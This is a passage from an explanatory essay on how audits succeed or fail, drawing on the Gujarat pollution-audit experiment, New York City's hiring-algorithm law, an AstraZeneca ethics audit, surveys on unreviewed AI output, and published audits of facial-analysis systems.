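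Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. In "decoupling", the organisation keeps the audited paperwork separate from the real work. At the insurer, a compliance officer might keep perfect records of human review while claims handlers approve each draft in two seconds. In "colonisation", the audit changes the work for the worse. Because the auditor counts notes, handlers might write one to justify every approval and have less time to read the customer's file.

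The old system in Gujarat supports part of this. Plants bought reports because the law required them, and the reports bore little relation to the pollution. But the reports gave little reassurance, since the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. The new arrangement made auditors more truthful and cut pollution, which is evidence against any claim that audits are bound to be rituals.

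Power mostly interpreted cases and didn't measure effects, so his book is better at explaining how an audit can become an empty ritual than at showing how often this happens. Good records are also useful to a well-run organisation, so it is hard to tell from the records alone whether a control works or is only a ritual.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, but doesn't cover whether recruiters question its scores.

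Early in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues published *Null Compliance*, a study in which 155 student investigators searched for audits from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is ignoring the law, has concluded that its tool isn't covered, or doesn't use such a tool at all.

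In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the work of the agency that enforces the law. According to his summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency also struggled to identify violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The law was therefore least effective against the employers who ignored it most. Applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them, so the agency couldn't rely on complaints to find these violations.

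State auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, where the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The breaches were not proven, but the size of the gap suggests that the agency's reviews were poor. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective" and mentions inaccurate compliance reviews and problems with handling complaints. The agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt, two consultants, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

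The comptroller's office, which can only recommend changes, has also audited the city government's own use of AI more than once. Comparing these audits gives a rough idea of how much such recommendations change. In its first audit, the office found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework" (City & State, 2023). Three years later it still found gaps, and one concern was that the city relied on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list included a record number of tools.

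A longer list could mean that the city has better control of its AI, or just that it uses more AI. Power would add that organisations tend to produce such lists once they expect to be audited.

### An ethics audit at AstraZeneca

Companies can also choose to be audited. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi spent 12 months observing AstraZeneca, a large drug company, as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit, which compares an organisation's conduct with a set of moral principles. They published the case study in 2022 as *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

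The main difficulties at AstraZeneca were ordinary governance problems. The company had to apply the same standards across a decentralised organisation, decide what the audit should cover, explain the changes to staff, and measure whether anything had improved. Much earlier research on such audits had dealt with technical questions, such as how to measure fairness.

An experienced auditor of fire safety or expenses would recognise all of these difficulties, which is mildly encouraging because companies can draw on decades of experience with them. Because outcomes are hard to measure, though, the study can show that an audit was feasible and what made it difficult, but not whether AstraZeneca's AI did less harm afterwards. It also covers only one company, which volunteered, and a company with something to hide is less likely to let researchers watch for a year.

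### Do audit firms check their own AI?

Firms that audit companies' accounts now use AI. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in the UK, published a review of how the six largest firms approve and monitor automated tools, including some that use AI. The firms had procedures for approving a tool before staff could use it, but they didn't formally measure how the tools affected the quality of audits. Where they monitored use, they mainly counted how many teams had adopted a tool.

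Approving a tool before use is a test of design, and these firms would be unlikely to accept such a test from a client as proof that a control works. Counting users also wouldn't have caught the invented references in the report that Deloitte Australia partly refunded. The review shows that the firms were in a poor position to know whether the tools made audits worse, but it doesn't show that they did.

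### Executives who trust AI without review

Workiva, which sells financial reporting software, surveyed executives in finance, auditing and sustainability in 2026 (*One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences*, 2026). Of the executives surveyed, 84% were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output without human review, and 26% said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached the board or people outside the company.

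In the survey, 84% of executives were confident that AI output in annual reports is accurate, with 45% very confident and 39% somewhat confident (Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*). People who prepare the reports were a little less confident, at 76%, and 89% of investors were concerned about accuracy (FM magazine's *AI errors and poor data quality fuel investor scrutiny*). The whole survey covered 2,272 professionals and 367 investors (Compare the Cloud's *A Quarter of Finance Executives Have Watched AI Errors Reach Their Boards*).

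The two headline figures are less contradictory than they look. They add up to 110%, so at least 10% of executives must have given both answers, but the rest of the 26% could in principle be people who don't trust unreviewed AI. An executive can also be fairly confident in a tool that has made one embarrassing mistake.

The 26% figure shows that internal audit sometimes finds AI errors, and sometimes finds them too late. It is not an error rate, because the other 74% include companies whose AI made no serious errors, companies that caught them in time, and perhaps companies whose internal auditors never looked. A company with better auditors might therefore look worse in this survey, as with the hospital units whose nurses reported more mistakes.

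### Do skipped checks lead to fines?

In October 2026, Enhesa, which sells information about regulations, published a survey of 273 senior managers at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) reports that 40% of compliance teams always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Among teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a regulatory fine, compared with 13% of other teams.

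The headline of that article presents this as cause and effect. In *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report*, Hodge (2026) more carefully reports only that teams that skip checks are nearly three times as likely to report a fine. The difference matters because badly run companies may both skip checks and break rules for other reasons. In the invented example below, 10% of teams at well-run companies and 40% at badly run ones receive a fine, whether or not they check their AI's output.

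| | 100 teams that skip checks | 100 teams that check |
|---|---|---|
| At well-run companies | 10 teams, 1 fined | 90 teams, 9 fined |
| At badly run companies | 90 teams, 36 fined | 10 teams, 4 fined |
| Total fined | 37 | 13 |

Checking has no effect in this example, yet the totals match Enhesa's percentages exactly. The real explanation is probably a mixture, since an expert who reads the AI's guidance must sometimes catch a mistake that would have led to a fine, but the survey can't show how often this happens.

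The respondents also chose to take part, and people who had recently dealt with a fine may have been more interested in the subject or more willing to admit that their team skips checks. A fine could have come before the team started using AI, or been unrelated to it. And Enhesa has a commercial interest in the answer, as Workiva does in its own survey.

A company could get better evidence by copying the method used in Gujarat. It could have an expert review a random half of its AI-generated guidance before anyone acts on it, then compare the number of breaches that inspectors later find in each half. For rules where a mistake could injure someone, it should review all the guidance and plant errors to measure how many the experts catch.

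### What makes an audit matter

The Gujarat experiment supports combining independent payment with re-checking, but it doesn't show that either works alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak without the other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and if nobody re-checked the readings, auditors could take the higher fee without doing better audits.

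The pollution study doesn't test whether publishing an audit changes what organisations do, because its reports went to the regulator. Some of the best evidence on publication comes from an audit of AI products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, which did worst on women with darker skin. When Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions later that year, all three companies had cut their error rates for these women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of about 31% and 23% for the same group.

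The three named companies improved quickly without a regulator ordering them to. But companies were not assigned at random, and these three might have been improving anyway. Retraining a model is also easier than persuading managers to stop punishing dissent.

The best evidence on whether audits change what organisations do comes from Brazil, where the federal government used a public lottery to choose which local governments to audit. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in 2018 that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8%, mainly because officials feared legal punishment. The effect is modest, but the random selection makes the estimate fairly credible.

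Follow-up has less direct evidence behind it. In Gujarat, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old arrangement after one of their readings at such a plant had recently been re-checked, but this comparison was not part of the randomised design. Following up should mean repeating the test that failed. If the insurer's handlers caught only 42 of 60 planted errors and the company then retrained them, the auditor should plant another 60 a few months later rather than accept the training records as proof.

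The AI Assurance Levels grade what an auditor can see, but these studies suggest that what happens before and after the audit matters as much. To find out how far to trust auditors hired by the companies, Illinois could send a second, publicly funded team to redo part of a few randomly chosen audits.
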